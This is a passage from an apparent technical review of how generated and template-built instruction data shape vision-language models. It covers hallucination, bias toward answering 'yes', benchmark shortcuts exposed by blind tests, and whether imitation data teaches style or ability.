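Li and colleagues tested four models whose instruction data came mostly from COCO. Each model mentioned objects that were absent from the COCO images it was describing. On average, 42% to 55% of these objects belonged to the ten most common of COCO's 80 categories. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables.

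This is only a correlation, since the encoder or the language model may have learned the associations before instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence by adding counterexamples to LLaVA's data, because only the data changed between their training runs. COCO's uneven depiction of men and women can pass into generated text in the same way.

### Annotation mistakes stated as fact

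Boxes and captions don't show how sure the annotator was. Liu and colleagues print part of the input for one LRV-Instruction image, which includes the captions "woman wearing long dress" and "a woman wearing a yellow dress". The two boxes have almost the same coordinates, so they probably show one woman. The prompt to GPT-4 includes a warning that boxes with a large overlap may refer to the same object. A template program that counts boxes would need its own rule for this, and without one it would answer "two" without marking the answer as uncertain.

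Another caption in the same input reads "elephant heard on rocks". A template would copy the misspelling, whereas GPT-4 can recognize that the annotator meant "herd". Language models can fix some annotation mistakes this way, but they can also introduce errors by changing unusual captions that were correct.

### Why most answers are "yes"

Annotators record what a picture contains and almost never what it lacks. Questions generated from their annotations are therefore mostly about things that are present, and the right answer is usually "yes".

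Half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are absent from the image, so the correct answer is "no". When Li and colleagues chose these objects at random, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of all questions, mPLUG-Owl to 96% and MultiModal-GPT to nearly 100%. Their accuracy was between 50% and 54%, close to chance. MiniGPT-4, which had been tuned on image descriptions instead of questions, answered "yes" 55% of the time. This is consistent with one-sided question data causing the bias toward "yes", but the models also differ in their encoders and language models. In training runs by Xu and colleagues, models trained on more GPT-4 data also answered "yes" more often.

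Adding questions with the answer "no" is difficult because a missing annotation is only weak evidence that an object is absent, as with the backpack in the park example.

### LRV-Instruction and its negative examples

Liu and colleagues designed LRV-Instruction to correct this imbalance. GPT-4 wrote more than 400,000 instructions with answers, covering 16 tasks such as captioning, attribute detection and multiple-choice questions. Most of the images come from Visual Genome, and the team added charts and news photographs with human captions. For each Visual Genome image, GPT-4 received the region captions and ten of the tasks, then wrote 20 instructions, some as questions and some as commands.

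A separate prompt asked for six misleading instructions per image, each with an explanation of what was wrong. The negative examples are of three kinds:

- **Nonexistent objects:** the instruction mentions an object, activity or interaction that is not in the image, such as a hot air balloon.
- **Existing objects with wrong attributes:** a woman is in the picture, for example, but not in the blue pants and pink shirt that the instruction describes.
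- **Wrong knowledge:** GPT-4 changes a name, event, date or number in the caption of a news photograph or chart, and the answer gives the correct fact.

In the manual check of 500 examples, annotators found 91% of the instructions appropriate for their images and 85% of the answers acceptable. Some of the remaining answers may wrongly deny that something is present, because GPT-4's only information about the images came from the region captions.

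To find the best mixture, the team trained models with different ratios of positive to negative examples, then asked each model for yes-or-no answers on the team's own evaluation set.

| Training examples | Accuracy on positive items | Accuracy on negative items | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Two positive to one negative | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Equal numbers | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
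| One positive to two negative | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| All negative | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

A model trained only on positive examples does hardly better than one that always answers "yes". Moving from a 2:1 ratio of positive to negative examples to equal numbers lowers the score on positive items by 3 points and raises the score on negative items by 35. Shifting the ratio further toward negative examples lowers the positive score by another 5 points and raises the negative score by only 1. The reversal in the last row is strong evidence that the balance of answers in the training data can produce a tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

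However, the evaluation items came from the same process as the training data. GPT-4's misleading questions may have a recognizable style, and a model could learn to answer "no" to that style without checking the image. Results on outside benchmarks are therefore more informative. The team retrained mPLUG-Owl with LRV-Instruction in place of LLaVA's data and kept the rest of its training mixture. On MME, the model's accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.69 on questions whose answer was "yes" and from 0.55 to 0.78 on those whose answer was "no".

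On POPE, the model's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.86 after retraining when the absent objects were chosen at random. When they were objects that often appear with those in the picture, accuracy rose only to 0.65, from 0.60 as measured by the team or 0.51 as measured by Li and colleagues. Training on negative examples largely stopped the model from answering "yes" to everything, but it still often said that absent objects were present if they would fit the scene.

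The three kinds of negative instruction also differ in difficulty. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10 against the region captions. The retrained model's accuracy score was 8.9 for nonexistent objects, 6.5 for wrong attributes and 6.3 for wrong knowledge, compared with 4.2, 2.5 and 2.6 for the original model. As with LLaVA-Bench, this grading can't account for anything the captions leave out. However, three human experts also ranked the retrained model first among the six they compared.

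### Replacing human captions with machine-made ones

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the people who wrote Visual Genome's region captions. They used GRiT, which finds objects and describes each one, gave its captions to GPT-4, and trained mPLUG-Owl on GPT-4's output. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, the model's accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.64 with human-written captions and 0.41 for the original mPLUG-Owl. The machine-made captions thus produced about 83% of the improvement that the human-written ones did.

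Developers can therefore apply the method to images that nobody has annotated. It still depends on human annotation indirectly, because captioning models such as GRiT learn from human captions. The generated data also inherits GRiT's blind spots. The team dropped every image in which GRiT detected fewer than 15 objects, so that GPT-4 had enough to work with. This filter excludes sparse scenes, a skew that the human captions did not impose.

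Some of the improvement may come from answer length rather than the captions. LRV-Instruction's answers are much shorter than LLaVA's, and a model that has learned to answer briefly may do better on GQA. The test also measures only accuracy on one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether machine-made captions lead to more hallucinations or stronger biases.

### The "yes" habit in later models

In 2023, LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" to about 95% of the POPE questions about absent but common objects. *CAST* reports a much lower rate for LLaVA-1.5 in its 2026 measurements, at 274 of 1,500 questions, or 18%. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "no" to 140 of the 1,500 questions about objects that were present, so its errors still lean towards "yes".

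The bias towards answering "yes" is clearer on harder questions. *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all tend to answer "yes" on NaturalBench, a benchmark of paired images and questions, even when the correct answer is "no".

Training data may not fully explain the tendency to answer yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly been tentative in blaming imbalanced data, and looks for a cause in how the model divides its attention between parts of its input. The two explanations are compatible, because one-sided data could teach a model to give the image too little attention. The ratio experiment shows that data can create the tendency in a 2023 model, but not how much of the tendency remaining in newer models comes from data.

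### Few phrasings and short answers

Templates can also skew how questions are worded. MiniGPT-4's instruction tuning used only four phrasings, all requests for a description. Liu and colleagues suspect that such narrow data is why some models describe the image at length whatever the user requests. Larger mixtures can also be repetitive. Song and colleagues found that the most common 0.4% of question forms accounted for 90% of the examples in LLaVA-1.5's data.

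Answers in template data are often a single word or number, and models trained on them learn to be brief. InstructBLIP's developers trained it on public datasets with mostly short answers, which they had put into a few instruction templates. When Li and colleagues asked for "a short caption", InstructBLIP wrote 8.5 words on average and LLaVA wrote 64.3. When they asked for "a brief description", the averages were 7.5 and 90.7.

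Under 4% of InstructBLIP's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 33% to 63% of LLaVA's, depending on the request. Caption length explains much, but not all, of this difference. In the short captions, 2.6% of the objects InstructBLIP mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 10.5% for LLaVA.

### How a model scores well without looking

The most consequential skew in template data is in how often each answer appears. In an invented example, a program generates 500 questions from scans of furnished rooms. The counting questions have four options (2, 3, 4 or 5) and the others have two.

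| Question | Answers in the data | Most frequent answer | Correct if always chosen | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chairs are there? | 2: 90, 3: 50, 4: 40, 5: 20 | 2 | 90 of 200 | 50 |
| How many doors are there? | 2: 80, 3: 15, 4: 4, 5: 1 | 2 | 80 of 100 | 25 |
| Which is closer, the books or the lamp? | Books: 46, lamp: 4 | Books | 46 of 50 | 25 |
| Is there a sofa? | Yes: 120, no: 30 | Yes | 120 of 150 | 75 |
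| **Total** | | | **336 of 500 (67%)** | **175 (35%)** |

A model that memorizes four answers scores 67% without any view of a room, but would score 35% if every answer were equally common. If the test questions come from the same program, the 67% looks like spatial understanding.

Researchers detect this with a blind test, either removing the image when they test a trained model or training a model on the text alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used both forms on benchmarks including VSI-Bench, which asks mostly template-built questions about videos of indoor scenes. They found skews much like the invented ones. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In the depth questions of CV-Bench, another template-built benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and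 a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

To see what a model learns from such data, the researchers generated 10,000 training questions using VSI-Bench's templates and different scenes, then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on them. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The gain without video, 18.8 points, was nearly as large as the 20.4-point gain with it. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the videos, though the model may still have learned to use them on some questions that it could also guess.

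The team also trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every question had been used for testing. Comparing the result with the model's score before this training shows how much of it came from the benchmark questions and how much from earlier training.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
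|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks built from templates have by far the largest gains. MMMU, which tests academic knowledge and doesn't use templates, has no gain, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, mostly from knowledge it already had. A single blind score can't distinguish such knowledge from the use of patterns in the templates.

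Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics, such as those about the size of a dishwasher, which hardly varies. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. This widened the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. On the questions that were kept, fine-tuning had still raised the score without video by 11.7 points, so the filtering left many shortcuts in place.

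### Blind tests on 3D scenes

The problem also affects models that take a 3D scan of a room as input. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, fine-tuned such models once with the scans and once on the text alone. One of them, LEO, scored 32.3 with scans and 33.0 without on the question set ScanQA. On SQA3D, which describes where the observer is standing, it scored 52.2 with scans and 50.6 without. The scans helped another model, Chat-Scene, more on SQA3D, where it scored 57.2 with them and 51.4 without.

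The researchers removed every SQA3D question that any of three models answered correctly both with and without scans, along with those that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. On the remaining questions, LEO's score fell from 52.2 to 19.1. Part of that fall occurred because LEO was one of the three models, so the filter deleted questions it had answered correctly. The fall in GPT4Scene's score, from 63.3 to 36.9, is a fairer indication because GPT4Scene was not used in the filtering.

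Ma and colleagues also changed the training so that guessable answers count for less. They multiply the loss on each token of the answer by

w = log p_blind / log p_current,

where p_blind is the probability that the text-only model gives the correct token, and p_current is the probability that the model in training gives it. If the text-only model gives it 0.9 and the current model 0.7, the weight is about 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, it is about 3.3. This raised LEO's score on the filtered questions from 19.1 to 29.3, but lowered it on the full SQA3D from 52.2 to 48.2. For Chat-Scene, 591 answers on SQA3D changed from right to wrong, and the text-only model had answered 413 of these questions correctly. A developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have rejected the better training method.

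### Other spatial results from 2025 and 2026

If models learn a dataset's regularities, their gains should not carry over to other datasets. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (Yeh, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that fit this prediction. Several models specialized in spatial questions improved greatly on VSI-Bench after fine-tuning but got worse on three other spatial benchmarks.

Some developers now test for this. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) warns that questions answerable from everyday knowledge, such as the typical width of a desk, may reinforce shortcuts. Its models score higher on the filtered VSI-Bench than the best proprietary models do on the original version. This suggests that its models learned more than answer frequencies, though training on similar questions can also raise the scores models get on the filtered version without visual input.

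Models can also score high without images even when they haven't been trained on the benchmark's templates. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 53.8% without images and 58.8% with them. Carefully designed spatial questions can avoid this problem. On the question-answering part of *Lost on Campus* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored about as well as chance with only the text and much better with images.

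Changing a question's format can by itself create a shortcut. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares asking a model how many blocks are in a picture with letting it choose from five numbers. The multiple-choice format can bring a large apparent improvement that does not depend on counting the blocks, since the improvement appears even when the model is not shown the picture. Testing a model without the image does not detect every shortcut, however. For example, a model could recognize a kitchen in the image and give the usual number of chairs for kitchens without counting them.

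### Templates and language models compared

Templates produce exact answers when the source annotations are exact. A program with access to a 3D scan can compute the area of a room or the distance between two objects, whereas a language model working from captions would have to guess. Template errors are also easier to trace, because each comes from an annotation or a rule. Language models write more varied questions and longer answers, and can correct an obvious error in a caption, but they add details that the source doesn't support.

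InstructBLIP's low hallucination rates are only weak evidence for favouring short answers from existing annotations over GPT-4's text, because the compared models differ in more than their data. InstructBLIP's answers are also too brief for many uses. A fairer experiment would produce both kinds of data from the same images and annotations, match the length of the answers, and train the same model on each set.

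Questions that don't come from templates can also be guessable. This is true of some questions in SQA3D and ScanQA, which were written by people. Ma and colleagues report a similar weakness in MSR3D, whose questions a language model helped to write. One of their examples is "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?", and the answer is almost always a television.

A developer can count the answers that a template program produces and adjust the program until they are balanced, but balancing the totals is not enough. SQA3D's developers had balanced its answers, and LEO still scored 50.6 on it without any input showing the rooms.

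## Training runs that change the amount or the generator of the data

HalluciDoctor's retraining runs compared repaired and unrepaired versions of the same dataset. Developers more often have to decide how much generated data to use and which model should write it. Several teams have varied one or the other, but changing the generator usually also changes the length, style and topics of the answers, so the cause of any difference in results is hard to identify.

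### One thousand GPT-4 examples after 187 human-labelled tasks

Xu and colleagues separated the contributions of human and generated data by training on them in turn. They used LLaVA's architecture with a 13-billion-parameter language model and a connector already trained on captions. In the first stage, they trained the model on all 187 human-labelled tasks in Vision-Flan. In the second, they trained it on 1,000 random examples from LLaVA's GPT-4 data, going through each one about eight times. The last column gives scores for LLaVA-1.5, which has the same encoder and language model but was trained on a mix of academic and GPT-4 data.

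| Benchmark | Human-labelled tasks only | After 1,000 GPT-4 examples | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1,537.8 | 1,490.6 | 1,531.3 |
| MM-Bench (multiple choice) | 69.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| MMMU | 34.4 | 34.3 | 33.6 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Simple image classification | 87.2 | 84.0 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench (free-form answers) | 38.5 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| MM-Vet (free-form answers) | 33.4 | 38.0 | 35.4 |

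The score on LLaVA-Bench doubled, while every multiple-choice or classification score stayed level or fell slightly. The 1,000 examples are unlikely to have doubled the model's visual ability. After the first stage, the model answered in a word or a short sentence, as its training data did, and LLaVA-Bench gives higher scores to full answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 data mainly adjusts the form of the responses. They attribute the small losses to bias and hallucination in the GPT-4 data. However, the score on POPE, which tests for invented objects, did not fall, so invented objects are an unlikely explanation at this amount of data.

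The team then varied the amount of generated data from 100 to 158,000 examples. The LLaVA-Bench score peaked at 1,000 examples and declined with more. The MME score never exceeded the one from training on human-labelled data alone. On POPE, larger amounts strengthened the bias towards "yes", so the model more often claimed that absent objects were present.

With more data in the second stage, the model also trains for longer after its last training on the human-labelled tasks, so some of the decline could be forgetting. A control run with the same number of extra human-labelled examples would settle this. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because a model that skipped the human-labelled stage also stopped improving on LLaVA-Bench after a small number of GPT-4 examples.

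### Mixing the data or training in two stages

Most developers mix human and generated data in a single stage. Xu and colleagues compared this with their own order.

| Training | GPT-4 examples | MME | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1,000 | 1,364.0 | 52.7 | 36.6 |
| Mixed | 158,000 | 1,317.9 | 63.9 | 36.8 |
| Two stages | 1,000 | 1,490.6 | 78.3 | 38.0 |

The LLaVA-Bench results differ because the mixture has only 1,000 long answers among 1.66 million mostly short ones, whereas in the two-stage run the long answers come last and are repeated. Even 158,000 GPT-4 examples make up only 9% of the mixture.

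The MME scores are harder to interpret. Training on human-labelled data alone gave 1,537.8, and mixing in 1,000 GPT-4 examples, or 0.06% of the total, gave 1,364.0. So few examples should not lower the score by 174 points. Either the runs differed in something besides their data, or MME varies a lot from run to run. Either way, the 47-point loss after the second stage is too small to be much evidence about the effect of GPT-4 data.

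### Replacing text-only GPT-4 data with GPT-4V data

GPT-4 had no access to the images when it generated data for these runs. Wang and colleagues tested whether a generator with access to the images produces better training data. They replaced the GPT-4 part of LLaVA-1.5's training mixture with LVIS-Instruct4V, which they generated with GPT-4V, and kept the academic datasets, architecture, image resolution and training schedule the same.

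| | Original GPT-4 data | GPT-4V data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | | | |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| MME | 1,510.7 | 1,472.9 | 1,528.2 |
| **13 billion parameters** | | | |
| LLaVA-Bench | 70.7 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| MM-Vet | 35.4 | 40.2 | 37.4 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| MME | 1,531.3 | 1,572.0 | 1,574.9 |

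The paper's headline results, 76.7 on LLaVA-Bench and 40.2 on MM-Vet, come from the larger model. The team got them by training on only the dataset's 110,000 conversations, leaving out its 110,000 descriptions, as it did by default.

Both models improved by four to seven points on the two benchmarks with free-form answers. Both did slightly worse on POPE, so using a generator that received the images as input did not reduce the kind of hallucination POPE measures. The MME score fell by 38 points for the small model and rose by 41 for the large one, which again looks like noise.

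The two datasets differ in more than access to the images. GPT-4V's bounding boxes came from LVIS, which labels the same COCO photographs with a far larger vocabulary of objects. The replacement contains only conversations, without LLaVA's descriptions and reasoning questions. The published GPT-4V answers are also longer than LLaVA's on the same photographs, and the LLaVA-Bench grader may give longer answers higher scores.

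Adding LLaVA's data back lowered both models' scores on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. Errors in this text-only data may have harmed the models, or its plainer answers may have diluted a style that the graders score highly. The rise in POPE scores favours the second explanation, since data with more false objects should not make a model better at rejecting them. A cleaner experiment would give one generator the same boxes and prompt, with and without the image, and match the length of the answers.

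### A small dose of GPT-4V descriptions that increased hallucination

An appendix to *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite outcome. The team first reduced hallucinations in Muffin, an open 13-billion-parameter model, by having human annotators correct false passages in 1,400 responses and training the model to prefer the corrected versions. GPT-4V still described images in more detail, so the team then fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long GPT-4V descriptions to try to teach it this skill.

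The new model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. Human annotators then checked 146 responses, of which 50 were long descriptions and 96 were answers to questions that mostly needed only a few words. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of error.

| Error | Muffin | RLHF-V | After GPT-4V descriptions | GPT-4V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6 | 21.9 | 45.2 | 22.6 |
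| Positions | 16.4 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| Numbers | 26.0 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Any | 74.7 | 55.5 | 75.3 | 45.9 |

The student named false objects in twice as many responses as its teacher, GPT-4V, so it did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. Yu and colleagues favour an explanation that John Schulman, then at OpenAI, gave in a talk, which is that training a model on answers far beyond its abilities teaches it to hallucinate.

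The proposed mechanism begins when GPT-4V describes a detail that the student's encoder blurs, such as the words on a small sign in a photograph. The student is still trained to produce those words. Since it can't read them in the image, it can only lower the training loss by predicting what such a sign usually says. Over many examples, it learns to state a likely detail wherever a detailed description would contain one, and it does the same with new images.

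However, the student's responses also contained more statements, and so had more chances to be wrong. If every object mention has the same chance of being false, a response with 1.8 times as many mentions contains a false object with probability 1 − (1 − 0.219)^1.8, or 36%, compared with the observed 45%. Applying the same factor to the other rows predicts 13% for positions (10% observed), 24% for numbers (21% observed) and 77% for any error (75% observed).

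Length alone therefore explains everything in the table except about nine points in the objects row, and with 146 responses that gap could be due to chance. The calculation is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and that growth is the same in every response and every kind of statement.

The 55.5% in the second column comes from training specifically against hallucination, and any later fine-tuning may undo some of that training's effect. After fine-tuning on the GPT-4V descriptions, the overall rate was almost exactly the same as in Muffin, before the human corrections.

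### Is the cause guessing or length?

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the two explanations against each other. The researchers took long, detailed captions and removed the details that the student model could not detect.

1. A language model turned each caption into questions, about twelve per image, such as how many limousines stand under a monorail track.
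2. The student, LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters, answered each question several times.
3. If it was wrong more than 20% of the time, the detail counted as unknown. On average, about six details per caption did.
4. Google's Gemini rewrote the caption without the unknown details. "Three limousines" became "vehicles".

The team fine-tuned the student on either the original human-written captions or the shortened ones, then measured the share of statements in the student's descriptions that contradicted a reference caption. Shortening the captions lowered this share from 47.2% to 33.7%. In a control, the researchers removed details at random, which lowered the share to 34.7%. Random cuts therefore brought more than 90% of the benefit, which weakens the evidence for the guessing explanation.

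Random cuts also remove some unknown details, probably about half. If unknown details were the main cause, random cuts should bring roughly half the benefit of targeted cuts. Targeted cuts did better on every measure, as Yanuka and colleagues stress, but only by one or two points. Both versions of the student wrote 55 words on average, down from 109, and covered much less of what the reference captions contained.

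The problem also occurs with human-written text. When the team trained the same student on human captions, human raters judged 33.4% of its statements false, compared with 19.3% when it was trained on Gemini's captions. The human captions were longer, and the student trained on them also wrote longer descriptions. For two other students, the source of the captions made almost no difference, and the raters saw only 20 images per model.

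These error rates are per statement and still fell when the descriptions got shorter, so length must do more than add chances for error. Later statements seem more likely to be wrong than earlier ones. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) traces this to how a model determines when to stop. It reports that LLaVA-1.5 does so by comparing its text with the image. Adding noise to the image, which left less to describe, made the model more likely to stop. Training on very detailed descriptions works against this, because the loss penalizes the model for assigning probability to stopping wherever the reference text continues.

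Yue and colleagues removed only that penalty and trained LLaVA-1.5 further on the same LLaVA data. Its descriptions shrank from 101 words to 76. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 15.4% to 11.3%, while the share of real objects it mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. If mentions are spread evenly over the text, more than a quarter of the mentions that were cut were false. The original LLaVA improved less, as its share of false mentions fell only from 13.8% to 13.2%, and it left out many more real objects.

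Longer answers raise CHAIR scores even without any change in training. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the score of one unchanged model rises steadily as the researchers allow it longer answers.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that models hallucinate more in longer responses because they run out of things to describe. When the researchers cropped images to a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt, hallucinations appeared earlier in the response. Across five different prompts for the same image, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one response, so they were not random.

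These findings partly reconcile the two explanations, answer length and details the model cannot see. Long training answers teach a model to keep writing after it has described what it can recognize, and it then starts to guess. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V and named false ones in about the same share of responses, so long answers are less of a problem for a model that recognizes more. Length still has the larger effect in the one experiment that separates the two, and a developer can control it without knowing what each student model can recognize.

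### A model that writes and corrects its own data

A stronger generator's data may be too hard for a student model, so a generator of similar strength might suit it better. In *VIGC* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues had a multimodal model write instruction data for 36,781 new COCO images. They first trained the model on LLaVA's GPT-4 data, both to invent and answer a question about an image and to answer a given question.

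Its first answers contained many hallucinations, especially in long descriptions. The researchers suspected that the model attends increasingly to its own text and less to the image, so they made it answer again, one sentence at a time. The model reads the question, writes a full answer, and keeps only the first sentence. It then extracts features from the image again, this time guided by the question and that sentence, and writes the next sentence. It repeats this process until it ends the answer.

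Wang and colleagues added the results to LLaVA's original data and retrained the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model. They used a version of LLaVA-Bench with 90 questions about 30 images.

| Training data | Description questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's data | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| With 36,000 uncorrected descriptions | 72.7 | 81.4 |
| With 36,000 corrected descriptions | 80.6 | 85.8 |

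The last two rows can be compared directly because they use the same images, questions and number of examples. The correction helped much less with conversations (83.3 to 84.0) and reasoning questions (82.6 to 83.3), where answers are short or depend less on the image. Replacing 10,000 of LLaVA's examples of each type, instead of adding new ones, raised the overall score only from 81.0 to 82.5.

It is less clear that the correction works by removing errors. In a published example, the first description of a cat watching television mentions books and a bowl. The corrected one drops them and adds that cats are fascinated by moving images. That remark can't misdescribe the picture because it isn't about the picture, and a grader that works from text may score it highly. CHAIR or POPE scores, which measure object hallucination, would be better evidence. Scores on two benchmarks that require outside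 knowledge do rise, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

VIGC also relies on a proprietary model, since its generator learned the task from GPT-4's text. But it shows that a student can improve by training on data from a model no stronger than itself. This improvement is hard to explain as a transfer of ability from a stronger model.

### The case that generated data teaches only style

The broader dispute began with text-only models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open language models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. However, the models did not improve or got worse on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving.

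The imitation models' style did become more like ChatGPT's. After the most training, the imitation model wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it wrote a list in 83% of those cases. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 98% of the imitation model's answers, up from 57%, whether or not they were correct. As a grader, GPT-4 also rated the imitation models highly, as the crowd workers had, which is a reason for caution about LLaVA-Bench.

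Gudibande and colleagues argue that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning only affects how it uses this knowledge. They found that larger base models helped far more than additional imitation data, and they predicted that multimodal models trained on OpenAI's outputs would have similar weaknesses. The Vision-Flan results fit this prediction well, since a thousand examples were enough to change the form of the model's answers and another 157,000 did not measurably improve what it could do.

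The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Gudibande and colleagues found an exception when they trained instead on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark Natural Questions.

| Model | Before | After broad ChatGPT data | After targeted ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

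ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed almost two thirds of the gap between it and the larger model. The authors take this to mean that imitation works for a narrow task. But the benchmark counts only exact matches, and the targeted answers were a few words long, whereas the broad data consisted of chat. Format may therefore explain some of the gain from the targeted data and some of the loss from the broad data. Six thousand examples can't contain many of the facts that the benchmark tests.

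Second, Vision-Flan's comparison of human and generated data also involves a difference in task variety. Vision-Flan has 187 tasks, while LLaVA's dataset has three types of example. When Xu and colleagues trained on about 100,000 human-labelled examples each time, the MME score rose from 723.9 with 10 tasks to 1,314.3 with 187. GPT-4 data may therefore have added little ability because it was narrow, and a generator with more varied instructions might have done better.

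Some developers now use both. *Bee* (2025) describes a training set that includes about 459,000 examples from Vision-Flan, some with long, step-by-step answers.

### The case that it teaches ability

The best evidence for ability comes from a different kind of data, chains of thought, which are written solutions that work through a problem before giving the answer. In *HoneyBee*, Bansal, Sachan and colleagues (2025) had a large model write such solutions for 350,000 pairs of images and questions, mostly about mathematics and diagrams, and built a dataset of 2.5 million examples. They trained open models of three sizes on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. The team did not use the last three benchmarks when choosing the data.

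| Model size | Average of ten benchmarks | DynaMath | LogicVista | MATH500 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.9 → 36.2 | 30.3 → 39.3 | 23.0 → 28.6 | 15.2 → 36.8 |
| 3 billion | 33.8 → 46.2 | 37.0 → 51.9 | 33.5 → 36.6 | 30.4 → 59.4 |
| 8 billion | 34.6 → 49.8 | 36.7 → 53.3 | 30.8 → 41.3 | 34.0 → 63.6 |

These benchmarks have definite answers, so a confident tone doesn't raise a model's score. Accuracy also kept rising as the team added images, questions per image and solutions per question. This is the clearest contrast with Vision-Flan, where the benefit ended at 1,000 examples.

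The steady gains with more data are evidence against one possible defense of the style view, that the models already had the necessary skills and only learned the habit of writing out the steps. If so, a small sample of solutions should have brought most of the benefit. The large gain on MATH500, which contains no images, suggests that much of the improvement was in reasoning with text. Bansal and colleagues also had an advantage over the developers of 2023 because they had known answers to many of their questions and could discard solutions that ended in a wrong one.

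The amount of data matters too. Gudibande and colleagues allowed that an enormous and more varied dataset might close the gap. *MMFineReason* (2026) describes one in which an open model with 235 billion parameters wrote 5.1 billion tokens of solutions, 34 times their maximum. A four-billion-parameter student trained on it outperformed the official eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reasoning model. The student and the generator also belong to the Qwen3-VL series, so the student may have started unusually close to its teacher.

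Gudibande and colleagues also conceded that they had tested only plain imitation. *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from scores, with a version that adds a teacher's answers and a reward for resembling them. Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters scored 55.0 on MMMU at the start, 57.2 after reinforcement learning alone, and 61.8 with the teacher added. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, the scores were 67.8, 69.5 and 74.5. The student and the basic method were the same, so the teacher's answers very likely caused the larger gains.

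On balance, models learned only style from the generated datasets of 2023, which were conversational, narrow and unchecked, but they learn more than style from large sets of generated solutions to problems with known answers. No experiment has yet shown that generated answers alone produce a comparable improvement in perception, such as reading smaller text or telling similar objects apart.

### Does a stronger generator make a better student?

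A few studies since 2025 have changed the generator and kept the student fixed. *E2E-GMNER* (2026) did this for the task of finding named people and things in images with text. Larger generators mostly led to better students, but GPT-4o's data was less useful to a Qwen student than data from the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The researchers suspect that a student learns more easily from its own model family, though they did not try a student from another family.

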